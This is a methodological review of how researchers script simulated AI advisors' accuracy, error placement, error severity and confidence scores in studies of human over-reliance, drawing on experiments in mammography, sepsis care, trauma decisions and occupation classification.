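Research on automation gives a rough idea of how closely people's reliance on it follows its reliability. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), when automation is more reliable than people are alone, they do better with it than without it, but not as well as they would if they depended on it completely. People depend on automation less as its reliability falls, but they may still depend on it below a reliability of about 0.75, even when they would do better to ignore it. The paper draws here on the 2007 work by Wickens and Dixon and an earlier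 study by Maltz and Shinar.

The 0.75 threshold varies with the person and the setting. By the formula for disagreements, advice stops being worth following when the advisor's accuracy drops below the person's own, so the threshold depends on the person's skill. The figure also comes partly from settings in which people attend to something else at the same time, where even a poor aid saves effort. Still, if people are slow to abandon an aid as its reliability falls below 0.75, a simulated advisor with 75% accuracy is close to the level where over-reliance is easy to produce.

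### Real systems and rare errors

How 75% compares with real systems depends on the system and on what counts as an error. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, collects figures for several medical systems in use or on trial. An autonomous system that screens for diabetic eye disease found 87.2% of the cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the people without the disease. Its overall accuracy is therefore around 90%, or two errors in 20 patients, whatever share of patients has the disease.

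Breast screening is even more accurate, mostly because cancer is rare. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists working with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, and another 1.55 per 1,000 were found between screening rounds. About 15 women in 1,000 had a false alarm. The radiologists and the software together therefore gave the right answer for roughly 98% of women. A radiologist would have to read about 3,200 examinations to meet five of the missed cancers. That is too many for a laboratory study, so experimenters include more errors, more cancers, or both than occur in practice. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used a set of mammograms in which half showed cancer, to examine how high prevalence and AI support affect radiologists' reading.

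Some other widely used systems are much worse. Researchers tested a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals had adopted and found that it detected 33% of sepsis cases and raised no alert in 83% of hospital stays without sepsis. Only 12% of its alerts were correct. These figures imply that about 7% of the stays involved sepsis and that the model classified about 80% of all stays correctly.

That overall accuracy is typical of a simulated advisor. But seven out of eight of the system's alerts were wrong, while it was right about 95% of the time when it gave no alert. Using a scripted advisor that is 80% accurate in both cases would feel very different. An experimenter who wants to imitate a real system has to match its error rate for each kind of advice as well as its overall error rate.

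Some systems are now more accurate than the people they advise. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4, a language model now several generations old, had a median score of 76% on written cases, against 74% for physicians without it. The model alone scored 92%. With a gap that large, the formula for disagreements implies that switching to the model's answer is nearly always the better choice, and under-reliance becomes a more serious mistake than over-reliance. Experiments with an advisor set to 75% accuracy can teach us little about this situation.

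When errors are rare, people may also stop checking for them. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes an editorial in which the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that readers used to good performance from an AI might overlook a change in it, for instance after a software update. The usual design can't test this, because participants who see an error every four trials never get used to good performance.

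The editorial accompanied an experiment in which readers from the British health service interpreted 60 mammograms with and without one vendor's AI. The researchers chose cases in which the AI missed 14 cancers and raised 14 false alarms, so it was right on just over half. On the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% alone and 39% with the AI. On the false alarms, their specificity was better with the AI, at 39% compared with 21% alone. If frequent errors put people on their guard, these readers should have been more alert than in ordinary work, yet their sensitivity still fell sharply when the AI failed to prompt them. The drop could be larger after a thousand good prompts, but this experiment can't show whether it is.

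An experimenter can get closer to real conditions by letting people use reliable automation for a while and then analyzing only the first failure. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues did this with two kinds of failure, wrong advice and missing advice, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. Each participant has only one first failure, so the design needs more participants. Estimating a group's rate of over-reliance to within ten percentage points either way, when the true rate is 0.3, takes about 80 participants per condition.

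### An opening run of correct advice

Many scripts begin with correct advice to make the advisor credible. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues did this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), an experiment with 27 radiologists. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing findings in breast images. A purported AI system suggested a category for every mammogram. Its suggestions were correct for the first ten and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

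The radiologists had good reason to think the system was real. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher, RSNA, includes pictures of the interface, which had an image evaluation step and a heat map that readers could switch off.

| Radiologists | Number | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
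|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop was significant in every group. When the system suggested too high a category, it also swayed the inexperienced radiologists more, with an average "degree of bias" of 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. Some of the wrong answers may not have matched the suggestion, so over-reliance was at most 80% among the inexperienced, 75% among the moderately experienced and 55% among the very experienced.

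Twelve wrong suggestions per reader is a lot by the standards of this research, but it supports conclusions only about groups, not about which individuals were easily misled. Among the inexperienced readers, the share correct on wrong-suggestion cases had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. With 12 trials each, chance alone would produce about 11.5 points even if all 11 readers were equally accurate on these cases. In the other two groups, the spread was smaller than expected from chance.

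The radiologists saw a suggestion for all 50 mammograms, so the comparison is between cases with right and wrong suggestions. A reading of the same cases without AI would show how many of the 12 cases with wrong suggestions radiologists misread anyway. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* included that comparison. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans both with and without AI annotations, some of which marked aneurysms that weren't there. For the scans with false alarms, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The AI's effect shrank with experience, much as in the mammography experiment, and here the unaided readings rule out the explanation that the cases were simply hard.

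Sánchez describes the ten opening correct suggestions as a way to establish the system's credibility. If the experimenters had scattered the 12 errors at random over all 50 mammograms, fewer than one reader in 20 would have started with ten correct suggestions. A run of ten out of ten is compatible with any true accuracy above about 72%, so a reader who noticed it could reasonably conclude that the system was very good. Readers would notice it even without feedback, since a competent radiologist will mostly agree with a system that is always right.

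But all 27 radiologists began with the same run of correct suggestions. Without a group that saw errors from the start, the experiment can't show whether that run made the later drop any larger. A second group with three wrong suggestions among the first ten mammograms, followed by the same 40, would have tested this. Reading times are another complication, because the same press release reports that radiologists spent less time per mammogram as the session went on, and all the wrong suggestions came after the opening run, when they were already speeding up.

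Sánchez objects that 12 errors in 40 is far above the rate of systems in clinical use. That is fair for breast screening, but not for the sepsis model. The objection also leaves open whether the high error rate makes the experiment overstate or understate how often each error misleads readers. Readers who see many errors may become warier than they would be in practice, in which case each rare error in a real clinic would mislead more of them. But they may also find it harder to stay vigilant when wrong suggestions keep coming, which would have the opposite effect.

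### Early errors, late errors and long sessions

Even without a deliberate opening run, the order of the trials gives participants different first impressions. If a script places five errors at random among 20 trials, about a quarter of participants will see an error on the first trial, while about 19% will see at least five correct recommendations before the first error. A study that doesn't control this mixes people who started out suspicious with people who started out trusting.

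People also change during a session, whatever the advisor does. Zhang and colleagues tested this by asking participants to read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation from five options. The prediction of a real statistical model appeared above each biography. The researchers put one model error in each block of five biographies and randomised the order of the blocks.

Among people who did all 50 tasks in one session, the fitted rate of over-reliance rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last. Agreement with the advisor also rose, from about 72% to 82%, while the time per task fell from about 24 seconds to 10. The fitted lines for agreement and over-reliance together imply that under-reliance fell by about ten points. People seem to have followed the advisor more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, which wasn't necessarily bad for their accuracy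 because it was right 80% of the time.

The effect is large enough to distort a comparison. Based on the fitted line, an experimenter using the same people and the same advisor would measure over-reliance of about 50% with all the errors in the first half of the session and about 57% with all of them in the second half. The estimate is rough because only 47 people took part across four conditions, so each point on the line comes from about a dozen people reacting to one wrong prediction.

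Zhang and colleagues suspected that fatigue from long sessions caused the over-reliance, so they also tried short ones. Half the participants got the tasks five at a time, through a link on their phones, with at least an hour between sets. In the regression, their over-reliance was about 11 points higher rather than lower, although a simpler analysis by participant found no significant difference. Some of them complained about the number of sessions, so the short format may have been tiresome too. The rise could also come from people learning to trust the system, which would happen in real use as well.

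The safest course is to balance the positions of the errors across participants and report over-reliance separately for early and late trials. To test whether early errors make people warier, the experimenter can give two groups the same cases in the same order and change only the advice on the first ten. One group sees three errors in those ten trials and the other sees none, and then both get the same last ten trials, which include three errors. Any difference in how the groups handle those later errors comes from the earlier advice, because fatigue and the cases are the same for both. Moving all the errors from the first half to the second would instead mix the effect of first impressions with the drift that Zhang and colleagues found.

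### Advice that is only partly wrong

Most scripts make each recommendation either right or wrong, but a script can also include second-best advice, which is common in ordinary life. In the augmented-reality study, a participant faced four coffee machines in every trial: the best, two middling ones and the worst. Each machine's time was the walking distance at one metre per second plus 15 seconds for every person in the queue. A machine 60 metres away with two people waiting (90 seconds) was therefore better than one 30 metres away with five (105 seconds). The researchers set the queues so that the best, middling and worst choices were at least ten seconds apart.

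The advisor's average of 0.75 counts each middling suggestion as half right, and the researchers scored participants' choices the same way. A reader of the paper could easily take "75% accuracy" to mean six correct suggestions out of eight, but the advisor named the best machine in only five (62.5%). Any study with graded advice should report both figures.

Grading the advice has a statistical benefit because it produces more errors at the same average score. This advisor made three errors in eight trials, where a right-or-wrong advisor would have made two. But the errors differ in kind, and the most interesting kind is rare. Each participant saw the worst suggestion only once per display, so the design can't measure how often one person accepts terrible advice.

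Grading also makes over- and under-reliance harder to define. The researchers count accepting a middling or worst suggestion as over-reliance. For comparison, they calculate that a person who chose machines at random would over-rely 0.75 times and under-rely 4.25 times in eight trials. The 0.75 comes from a one-in-four chance of accepting each of the three imperfect suggestions. The 4.25 fits if under-reliance includes every rejection of the best suggestion (5 × 0.75) and every switch from a middling suggestion to the worst machine (2 × 0.25). By that rule, someone who swaps one middling machine for the other counts as relying appropriately, despite gaining nothing.

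A simple addition is to report the points people lose by following the advisor. Two participants who each accept one of the three imperfect suggestions are equally over-reliant, but the one who accepts a middling machine loses half a point and the one who accepts the worst machine loses a whole point.

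## Choosing which cases the advisor gets wrong

After setting the advisor's accuracy, an experimenter still has to choose which cases it gets wrong. People treat advice differently on cases they find easy and cases they find hard, so the same behaviour can look like a success or a cause for concern depending on that choice.

### One accuracy, opposite findings

Suppose participants judge 20 cases, ten easy and ten hard, each with two possible answers. People working alone are right on 90% of the easy cases and 50% of the hard ones, or 70% overall. A simulated advisor makes five errors, so its accuracy is 75%. When participants disagree with the advisor, they switch to its answer on 20% of the easy cases and 60% of the hard ones, whether or not it is right.

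On an easy case with wrong advice, 10% of participants start with the advisor's wrong answer. Of the other 90%, 20% switch to it, which adds 18 percentage points, so over-reliance is 28%. On a hard case, 50% start out wrong and 60% of the rest switch, which adds 30 points, so over-reliance is 80%.

| Where the five errors fall | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Switch rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
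| All on easy cases | 28% | 16% | 40% | 81% |
| Spread evenly | 54% | 14% | 45% | 76% |
| All on hard cases | 80% | 12% | 53% | 71% |

Participants behave the same way in every row. When all the advisor's errors fall on easy cases, participants score six points higher than the advisor, which counts as synergy. When all the errors fall on hard cases, participants score four points lower than the advisor, and a researcher would probably warn about over-reliance.

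Final accuracy on a case depends on *h*, people's accuracy alone, and *s*, the share of those disagreeing with the advice who switch. It is h + (1 − h)s after correct advice and h(1 − s) after wrong advice. The difference is s, so each advisor error lowers final accuracy on that case by the switch rate. These participants would reach 86% with a perfect advisor. Five errors on easy cases would lower that by 5 points (5 × 0.2 ÷ 20), and five on hard cases would lower it by 15.

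If people switched equally often on easy and hard cases, error placement would affect over-reliance but not final accuracy. With a 40% switch rate on all cases, final accuracy would be 72% for any placement, but over-reliance would be 46% with all the errors on easy cases and 70% with all of them on hard cases. The gap comes from participants who had the wrong answer before they saw the advice. Their number depends on the error overlap, which an experimenter can measure as people's unaided error rate on the cases the advisor gets wrong. This overlap is 10%, 30% and 50% in the three rows of the table.

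Relative self-reliance (RSR) leaves out these participants, but it also depends on which cases the advisor gets wrong. It would be 80%, 66% and 40% in the three rows, because people give up right answers more readily on hard cases.

People seem to follow wrong advice more on hard cases. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) tested this using a real model's errors on the five-occupation biography task from the long-session experiment. The researchers scored each biography's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it without AI, from 0 if everyone chose the same occupation to 1 if the answers were spread evenly over all five. A biography on which 60% chose the most popular answer scored 0.5.

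The researchers then picked 14 biographies that the model had misclassified, with difficulties from 0.1 to 0.66. Each of the 200 participants saw five of these errors and 14 correct predictions. Agreement with the wrong predictions rose steeply with difficulty. Part of that rise is error overlap, since more people make the same mistake as the model on their own when a case is hard. The researchers limited this by dropping 11 candidate biographies on which pilot volunteers mostly made the same mistake as the model.

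The placement of errors also affected whether explanations appeared to help. About half the participants saw highlights on words that had influenced the prediction. They agreed with wrong predictions less often than people without highlights on easy biographies, but slightly more often on the hardest ones. Based on the reported odds ratios, the effect reversed at a difficulty of about 0.5. An experimenter who used only the easy errors could have concluded that highlights reduce over-reliance, while one who used only the hardest could have concluded that they don't. The reversal is not firmly established, because the two groups did not differ significantly within any band of difficulty once the researchers compared them with people's unaided answers.

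### Scattering errors at random

Experimenters who have no reason to prefer one case to another usually choose at random which cases the advisor gets wrong. The advisor is then equally likely to fail on any case, so its errors are unrelated to the difficulty of a case, its features or the mistakes people make. Few trained models behave like this. Random placement also produces errors that look strange, because the advisor gets some easy cases wrong that nearly everyone gets right.

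A single random draw may also split the errors very unevenly between kinds of case. If an experimenter draws five errors from the 20 cases in the example, there is a 30% chance that at least four will fall on the same kind of case. Over-reliance will be about 38% or lower in half of those scripts and about 70% or higher in the other half. Across all possible scripts, over-reliance has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, even though the participants are the same.

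If the advisor gets the same cases wrong for every participant, recruiting more people doesn't reduce the bias from that choice of cases. Drawing the wrong cases anew for each participant turns this bias into random noise, which a larger sample does reduce. Experimenters can also make two versions of the advice and swap the correct and wrong cases between them, as Pearson and colleagues did with the faces in their study. The simplest fix is to set the number of errors on easy and hard cases in advance and randomise which cases are wrong within each group.

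### Errors on borderline cases

Some experimenters put the errors where a real system would plausibly make them. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this for a system meant to help emergency teams treat injured children. Their 35 participants, mostly surgeons and emergency physicians, listened to reports on 12 simulated patients and decided under time pressure whether each needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

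The researchers based the patients on real records from one hospital. They used statistical models to find 28 patients whose need for transfusion or surgery was borderline, meaning that the estimated risk was medium or close to it. Two physicians then independently judged whether the patients with a borderline need for transfusion had really needed blood. The researchers removed four patients on whom the physicians disagreed and used 12 of the remaining 24.

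For six of the 12 patients, a simulated system gave two recommendations, one about blood and one about surgery. Three of these 12 recommendations were wrong, so the advisor's overall accuracy was 75%. The researchers put all three on borderline decisions to make the mistakes look realistic, so the advisor was right on every clear decision. Of the 24 decisions that each participant made, 15 were borderline. If these were spread evenly over the conditions, the advisor was right on about 60% of the borderline decisions that it advised on.

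In 71 decisions, participants were still working on the patient when a wrong recommendation appeared. Their final answer matched it in 34, an over-reliance rate of 48%. But in 26 of those 34, they had chosen the wrong answer before they saw the recommendation.

| | Decisions | Switched after the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Right before a wrong recommendation | 31 | 2 (6%) |
| Wrong before a correct recommendation | 66 | 15 (23%) |

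These experts hardly ever gave up a right answer. The 48% mostly reflects how hard the decisions were, and on its own it is a very misleading measure of the advisor's influence. Even so, participants were more often right with the recommendations and a summary of the patient's data than with no AI support (odds ratio 1.8).

Borderline placement assumes that the experimenter knows the right answer in the cases where it is most open to dispute. For brain surgery, Mastrianni and colleagues based the right answer on whether the patient had actually received it, which reflects what earlier doctors decided and not necessarily what was best. A participant who accepts "wrong" advice on a borderline patient may have made a defensible choice. Borderline placement imitates a competent model in ordinary use well, but it provides little evidence about whether people would catch an obvious mistake.

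### One systematic blind spot

An advisor can also be wrong every time on one recognisable type of case. People can, in principle, learn this pattern and then know when to ignore the advice.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied how an AI's pattern of errors affects the people using it in their 2019 paper *Beyond Accuracy*, using an invented task and a simulated AI. They described the AI by its error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. A boundary is simple if a short rule describes it, such as "wrong on small red objects", and predictable if the AI always fails on the cases that rule describes instead of only sometimes. People did better with the AI when its boundary was simple and predictable, and they found the boundary harder to learn when each object had more features.

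To work out the possible benefit, suppose people alone are right 60% of the time and three advisors are each 80% accurate.

| Advisor's errors | Best use of the advisor | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always wrong on a recognisable 20% of cases | Accept advice on the other 80%, judge the 20% alone | 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 92% |
| Wrong half the time on a recognisable 40% of cases | Accept advice on the other 60%, judge the 40% alone | 60% + 0.4 × 60% = 84% |
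| Scattered without a pattern | Accept everything | 80% |

When there are only two possible answers and the advisor's errors fall in a predictable blind spot, a participant who knew the blind spot could score 100% by reversing the advice there. Scattering the errors therefore removes most of what a participant could gain by understanding the advisor, which matters a great deal in a study of training or explanations.

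Participants may not learn the pattern, though. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, showed people images of simulated tissue made of dark and light cells. For half the participants, mostly dark cells meant that the patient had an invented disease, and for the other half, mostly light cells did. A fictitious AI labelled each image. It was right on 50 of 60 images and wrong on the ten with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. None of those ten images appeared in the first ten trials, so that participants would trust the AI before it failed.

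The task was easy. In the first experiment, people without the AI misclassified an average of 0.7 of the ten problem images, and people with it misclassified 2.2. In the second experiment, the error rates were 6% without the AI and 35% with it. Both groups made almost no errors on the other kinds of image. The AI group made more errors in the second half of the assisted trials than in the first, although the pattern had become easier to spot. In that experiment, 58% of the assisted participants reported noticing mistakes in the advice.

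People kept making some of the AI's errors after it was removed. In the second experiment, people who had worked with it still misclassified 18% of the problem images, compared with 5% for those who had never seen it. Of five images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, they also put 2.9 on average into the category the AI had wrongly favoured, compared with 2.2 for the others. In a third experiment, the error rate was 37% with the AI and 33% afterwards without it. Systematic errors scripted into an advisor can therefore bias later trials, so an experimenter who wants each participant to work both with and without the advisor should have some of them start without it.

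Vicente and Matute argue that systematic errors may affect people more deeply than occasional random ones. This is plausible, since scattered errors give people no wrong rule to learn. But no group in their experiments saw the same number of errors scattered over all the image types, so the results can't show how much of the effect came from the errors being systematic.

A blind spot also yields less information than the number of advisor errors suggests. In the second experiment, participants' error rates on the ten problem images had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points in the AI group. It would have been about 15 points if everyone had had the same 35% chance of error on each image. Evidently some people followed the advice nearly every time and others almost never did. As a result, ten responses from each person gave only about as much information about the group's average as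 one and a half independent responses would have, so adding people improves the estimate much more than adding advisor errors of the same kind.

To learn which cases an advisor gets wrong, people also need to see what sets those cases apart. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023), participants decided in the sequential format whether a probe should land on Mars, with advice from an "AI Mission Computer". In one phase, with 90 participants, the computer was right on six of ten landings and failed only in certain weather. The researchers chose this pattern because models trained on clean data often fail when conditions are noisy or unfamiliar, and they didn't tell participants about it.

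Some participants saw information about satellites, weather and the probe's angle of entry before the landing data, and others saw only the landing data. Those with the extra information agreed less often with the computer when it was wrong, but their agreement fell only towards 40%, so they still accepted many wrong recommendations.

Srivastava and colleagues interpret this as participants getting a better idea of when the computer fails. But the weather information may also have helped participants judge the landing themselves. In an earlier phase with a computer that was always right, participants who saw this information made better decisions before any advice appeared. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could ask participants at the end to predict the advisor's errors on new cases, or make the advisor's errors depend on something irrelevant to the right answer, such as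 the name of the landing site.

### Errors that resemble human errors

An experimenter can choose the advisor's errors by how well people do on each case, rather than by type of case. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022) compared equally accurate advisors that either shared people's errors or avoided them.

The researchers used three tasks with two possible answers: whether someone on a speed date wanted to see the other person again, whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years, and whether a person in a photograph was over 21. Each task had 50 cases. In a first study, about 100 people per task judged all 50 without advice. The researchers then reversed some of the correct answers to create three kinds of advisor. Human-like advisors were wrong on the cases that the fewest people had got right, advisors the paper calls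 "anti human-like" were wrong on the cases that the most people had got right, and random advisors were wrong on cases chosen at random.

Each kind of advisor had two accuracy levels for each task. One was 84%, and the other was the share of cases that the majority of people had got right, which was 60% for crime, 64% for dating and 76% for age. Combining three kinds, three tasks and two accuracy levels gave 18 advisors. At the lower accuracy, a human-like advisor was wrong on exactly the cases that most people had got wrong, so its advice was the majority opinion.

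In the main experiment, 596 people made 50 predictions each in the sequential format. After each of the first 25 cases, they learned whether they and the advisor had been right. For the other 25, they got no feedback but won or lost 10 cents per answer.

| Advisor's errors | First answer differed from the advice | Switch rate | Switched when the advice was correct | Switched when the advice was wrong |
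|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 26% | 43% | 47% | 34% |
| Random | 44% | 31% | 37% | 21% |
| Anti human-like | 57% | 26% | 36% | 12% |

(The last two columns follow from the coefficients of a regression, so they are estimates.)

When people disagreed with the advisor, they were much more likely to switch to its answer if it was human-like. They also rated the human-like advisor as more useful, easier to predict and about six percentage points more accurate than the anti human-like one, although the two were equally accurate. But they disagreed with it less often, so it had fewer chances to influence them. Of all answers, 11% changed to match the human-like advisor's, compared with 15% for the anti human-like one. Which advisor appears more influential therefore depends on whether a study reports the switch rate or the overall rise in agreement.

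Grgić-Hlača and colleagues see no evidence that the similarity of errors helps people tell good advice from bad. But by the estimates in the table, people switch to correct advice more often than to wrong advice, by 13 points with the human-like advisor and by more than 20 with the anti human-like one. The simplest explanation is probably case difficulty. The anti human-like advisor makes its errors on easy cases, where people are sure enough to reject them, so people appear to have better judgment without being any better at evaluating advice.

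Participants' final answers were slightly more accurate with the anti human-like advisor, though the difference was only just significant. In the worked example, too, final accuracy was best when the advisor's errors fell on easy cases. The example assumed that people switch equally often whether or not the advice is right, but all three groups switched more often to correct advice. Someone who slips on an easy case probably recognises the right answer on seeing it, and someone who gets an easy case right has little reason to switch.

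Errors on easy cases can also damage trust in the rest of the advice. In *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids* (2006), Poornima Madhavan, Douglas Wiegmann and Frank Lacson had participants look for targets with the help of an automated aid. The aid failed only on difficult trials for some participants and on easy trials for others. Those who saw it fail on easy trials trusted it less, disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, and performed worse overall. Papenmeier and colleagues, as summarised by Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, likewise found that people underrate an AI's accuracy when it fails on easy tasks.

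This effect could reverse the result of the worked example. With all five errors on easy cases, participants scored 81% because they still switched to the advisor's answer in 60% of their disagreements over hard cases, where the advisor was always right. If the obvious mistakes made them lose confidence and they switched in only 36%, they would score 75%, the same as the advisor alone. At any lower rate they would score below the advisor, and there would be no synergy. The choice of which cases the advisor gets wrong therefore affects people's answers on those cases directly, and their answers on the other cases by changing their opinion of the advisor. The two-group design that tests for the effect of early errors can also measure this change in opinion, if one group first sees errors on easy cases and the other on hard ones, and both then get the same hard cases with the same advice.

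The advisors in the 2022 experiment were extreme. The anti human-like advisor for the crime task, which was 60% accurate, was wrong on the 20 cases that people found easiest and right on all the others. It's hard to imagine a trained model doing this, and Grgić-Hlača and colleagues acknowledge that real advisors may differ less. Their results are best read as showing how much the choice of wrong cases can change the outcome, with most real models falling between these extremes.

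### How wrong the advice is

When a task has more than two possible answers, the experimenter also has to choose which wrong answer the advisor gives. People will probably find a near miss harder to reject than an absurd error. In the biography task, for example, "surgeon" is a more tempting wrong label for a physician than "teacher". Two advisors that are wrong on the same five cases can therefore produce different amounts of over-reliance, depending on which wrong labels the experimenter picks.

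The severity of an advisor's errors matters most where bad advice could hurt someone. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, had 19 intensive-care physicians treat six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The room had a mannequin, monitors and an experimenter playing the nurse. For each patient, the physician prescribed doses of fluid and a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), saw a recommendation from an invented AI, and then confirmed or changed the prescription.

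The recommended doses were safe for four of the patients and extreme overdoses or underdoses for the other two. Other doctors who tried out the cases showed 93% agreement with the researchers' labels of safe and unsafe. The first patient always came with safe advice, so that an extreme recommendation wouldn't lower the physician's opinion of the AI at the start.

The physicians' final vasopressor doses differed from the unsafe recommendations by an average of 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.04 for the safe ones. The physicians also looked at the AI's screen more when the advice was unsafe. For fluids, the average difference was about the same, at 155 millilitres an hour for unsafe advice and 171 for safe advice. We can't tell from these differences alone whether physicians moved towards the unsafe fluid doses or had planned something similar anyway.

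The researchers deliberately chose extreme doses to get a lower bound on how often physicians follow dangerous advice. They argue that doctors would find a borderline dose harder to reject. This is a reasonable guess and agrees with the biography experiment, but it needs its own test. In the trauma study, where every wrong recommendation was borderline, experts who had already answered correctly abandoned their answer in only 2 of 31 decisions. Expertise, time pressure and having already answered may have mattered more there than how obvious the error was.

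As with the coffee machines in the augmented-reality study, how readily people accept an error is a poor measure of the harm it does. Suppose a physician plans the correct dose, 10 units. If an advisor recommends 14 and the physician gives the advice a weight of 0.5, the final dose is 12. If the advisor recommends 60 and the weight is only 0.1, the final dose is 15. The weight of advice is five times as high for the first recommendation, but the second leads to a larger dosing error. Experimenters who vary the severity of errors should report how far the final decision is from the right answer as well as the weight of advice.

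Mixing near misses and absurd errors in one script causes problems if the experimenter doesn't control their order. An absurd error early in the session may make people suspicious of every later recommendation, much as errors on easy cases do, so the measured response to the near misses depends on when the absurd error appeared. Putting the absurd errors after the near misses avoids this, although the response to the absurd errors then reflects the trust people have built up by that point.

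### Errors that people make up

An experimenter who writes the errors by hand has to guess how a model would fail. In their preliminary study *Wizard of Errors*, Jansen and Colombo (2022) observed people trying to do this. They built a web tool for designers who run Wizard of Oz studies of machine-learning systems. For every object, the tool offers the correct label and four kinds of error.

| Kind of error | Example |
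|---|---|
| Similarity error | The system labels salt as sugar |
| Wild error | The system labels salt as a carrot |
| Segmentation error | The system responds to something in the background |
| No recognition | The system gives no answer |

Ten design students, who had each used machine learning in at least one project, used the tool with a video of someone adding 12 ingredients to bowls on a smart kitchen counter. For each ingredient, they chose a correct or wrong label and a confidence score. They did this once with a target accuracy of 50% and once with 70%, while the tool displayed the accuracy of their labels so far.

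The students mostly chose similarity errors and made hardly any wild errors, because it felt unnatural to send a label with no connection to the object. Gaps in their own knowledge also affected the system's errors. On coconut oil, which some of them had never used, 85% of their predictions were wrong, compared with 32% for the other ingredients. They assumed that eggs and carrots were easy for a machine to recognize because of their distinctive shapes, and did not consider that these foods can be sliced, grated or cooked. They were also reluctant to make mistakes, and averaged 59% accuracy when they aimed for 50%.

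The students' scripts therefore had high error overlap. The scripted errors fell on things the students found unfamiliar and looked like errors a person might make. Experimenters who choose errors the same way will tend to produce an advisor like the human-like one in the 2022 experiment, which people trusted more and followed more readily. Over-reliance measured with such a script may be higher than with an equally accurate model whose errors are less human-like.

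Jansen and Colombo call their findings preliminary, and the evidence is limited. All ten students came from one university, and none ran a study with real users. The researchers also compared the students' behaviour with what is generally known about models, not with the output of an actual classifier on the same video. One reported difference is doubtful. The students gave higher confidence scores to correct answers, and the paper contrasts this with real models, which can be just as confident when wrong. But any reasonably calibrated model is also more confident, on average, when it is right.

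The researchers suggest that the experimenter choose beforehand how many errors of each kind the system will make and let the tool assign them at random. This would bring back the wild errors, but it would also spread them over the objects in a way no model does. If a trained model for the task exists, the experimenter can instead copy the cases it fails on and the wrong answers it gives.

### Finding out which cases are hard

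Every rule for placing the advisor's errors, except random scattering, requires knowing something about the cases before the experiment starts, and even random scattering is safer with that knowledge. For rules based on difficulty or error overlap, the pilot that helps set the advisor's accuracy also has to measure people's accuracy on each case. Intuition is a poor substitute for this measurement, as the students' assumptions about eggs and carrots suggest.

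A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of how accurately people judge each case. With 12 people, the 95% margin of error can be as large as 28 percentage points. With 100 people it is at most about 10, the margin that Grgić-Hlača and colleagues accepted. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues selected their biographies with 12 volunteers, aiming for an even spread of difficulty, and then measured difficulty again with about 129 participants per biography. The new scores clustered between 0.4 and 0.5. The team had planned for this by having each participant label some biographies without AI at the start of the main study, so their analysis didn't depend on the volunteers' scores.

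In the sequential format, participants' first answers provide the same information without extra data collection, but only after the errors are in place. Experimenters can use these answers to check the placement and, with some further arithmetic, to correct for it. But they can't use them to recover data the design never collected, such as responses to errors on easy cases if all the errors fell on hard ones.

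Experimenters who have the resources should therefore vary the placement of errors between participants. Half the participants get a script with most of the errors on easy cases, and half get one with most of them on hard cases, at the same accuracy. If a new interface reduces over-reliance in both halves, the finding probably doesn't depend on placement. If it works in only one, as the highlighted words seemed to, the experimenter has learned which errors the interface helps with.

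## Scripting confidence scores and explanations

After choosing which recommendations will be wrong, the experimenter can attach a confidence score and an explanation to every recommendation. Both suggest to participants which advice to believe, so two scripts with identical advice can lead participants to rely on it to very different degrees.

### Calibration and discrimination

Papers often conflate two properties of a confidence score, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the scores match the share of advice that is right at each score. If the scores are well calibrated, 80% of the recommendations given with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the scores separate right advice from wrong advice. Li and Steyvers (2025) call it "metacognitive sensitivity" in *Beyond Accuracy*, which shares only its main title with the paper by Bansal and colleagues.

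Researchers usually measure calibration by the expected calibration error (ECE). They group the trials by score and calculate

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here N is the number of trials, n_b the number in group b, acc_b the share of the group's recommendations that are right, and conf_b the group's average score. An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration. Researchers measure discrimination as the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong recommendation in which the right one has the higher score, counting ties as half. A result of 0.5 means the scores carry no information about errors, and 1.0 means every right recommendation scores higher than every wrong one.

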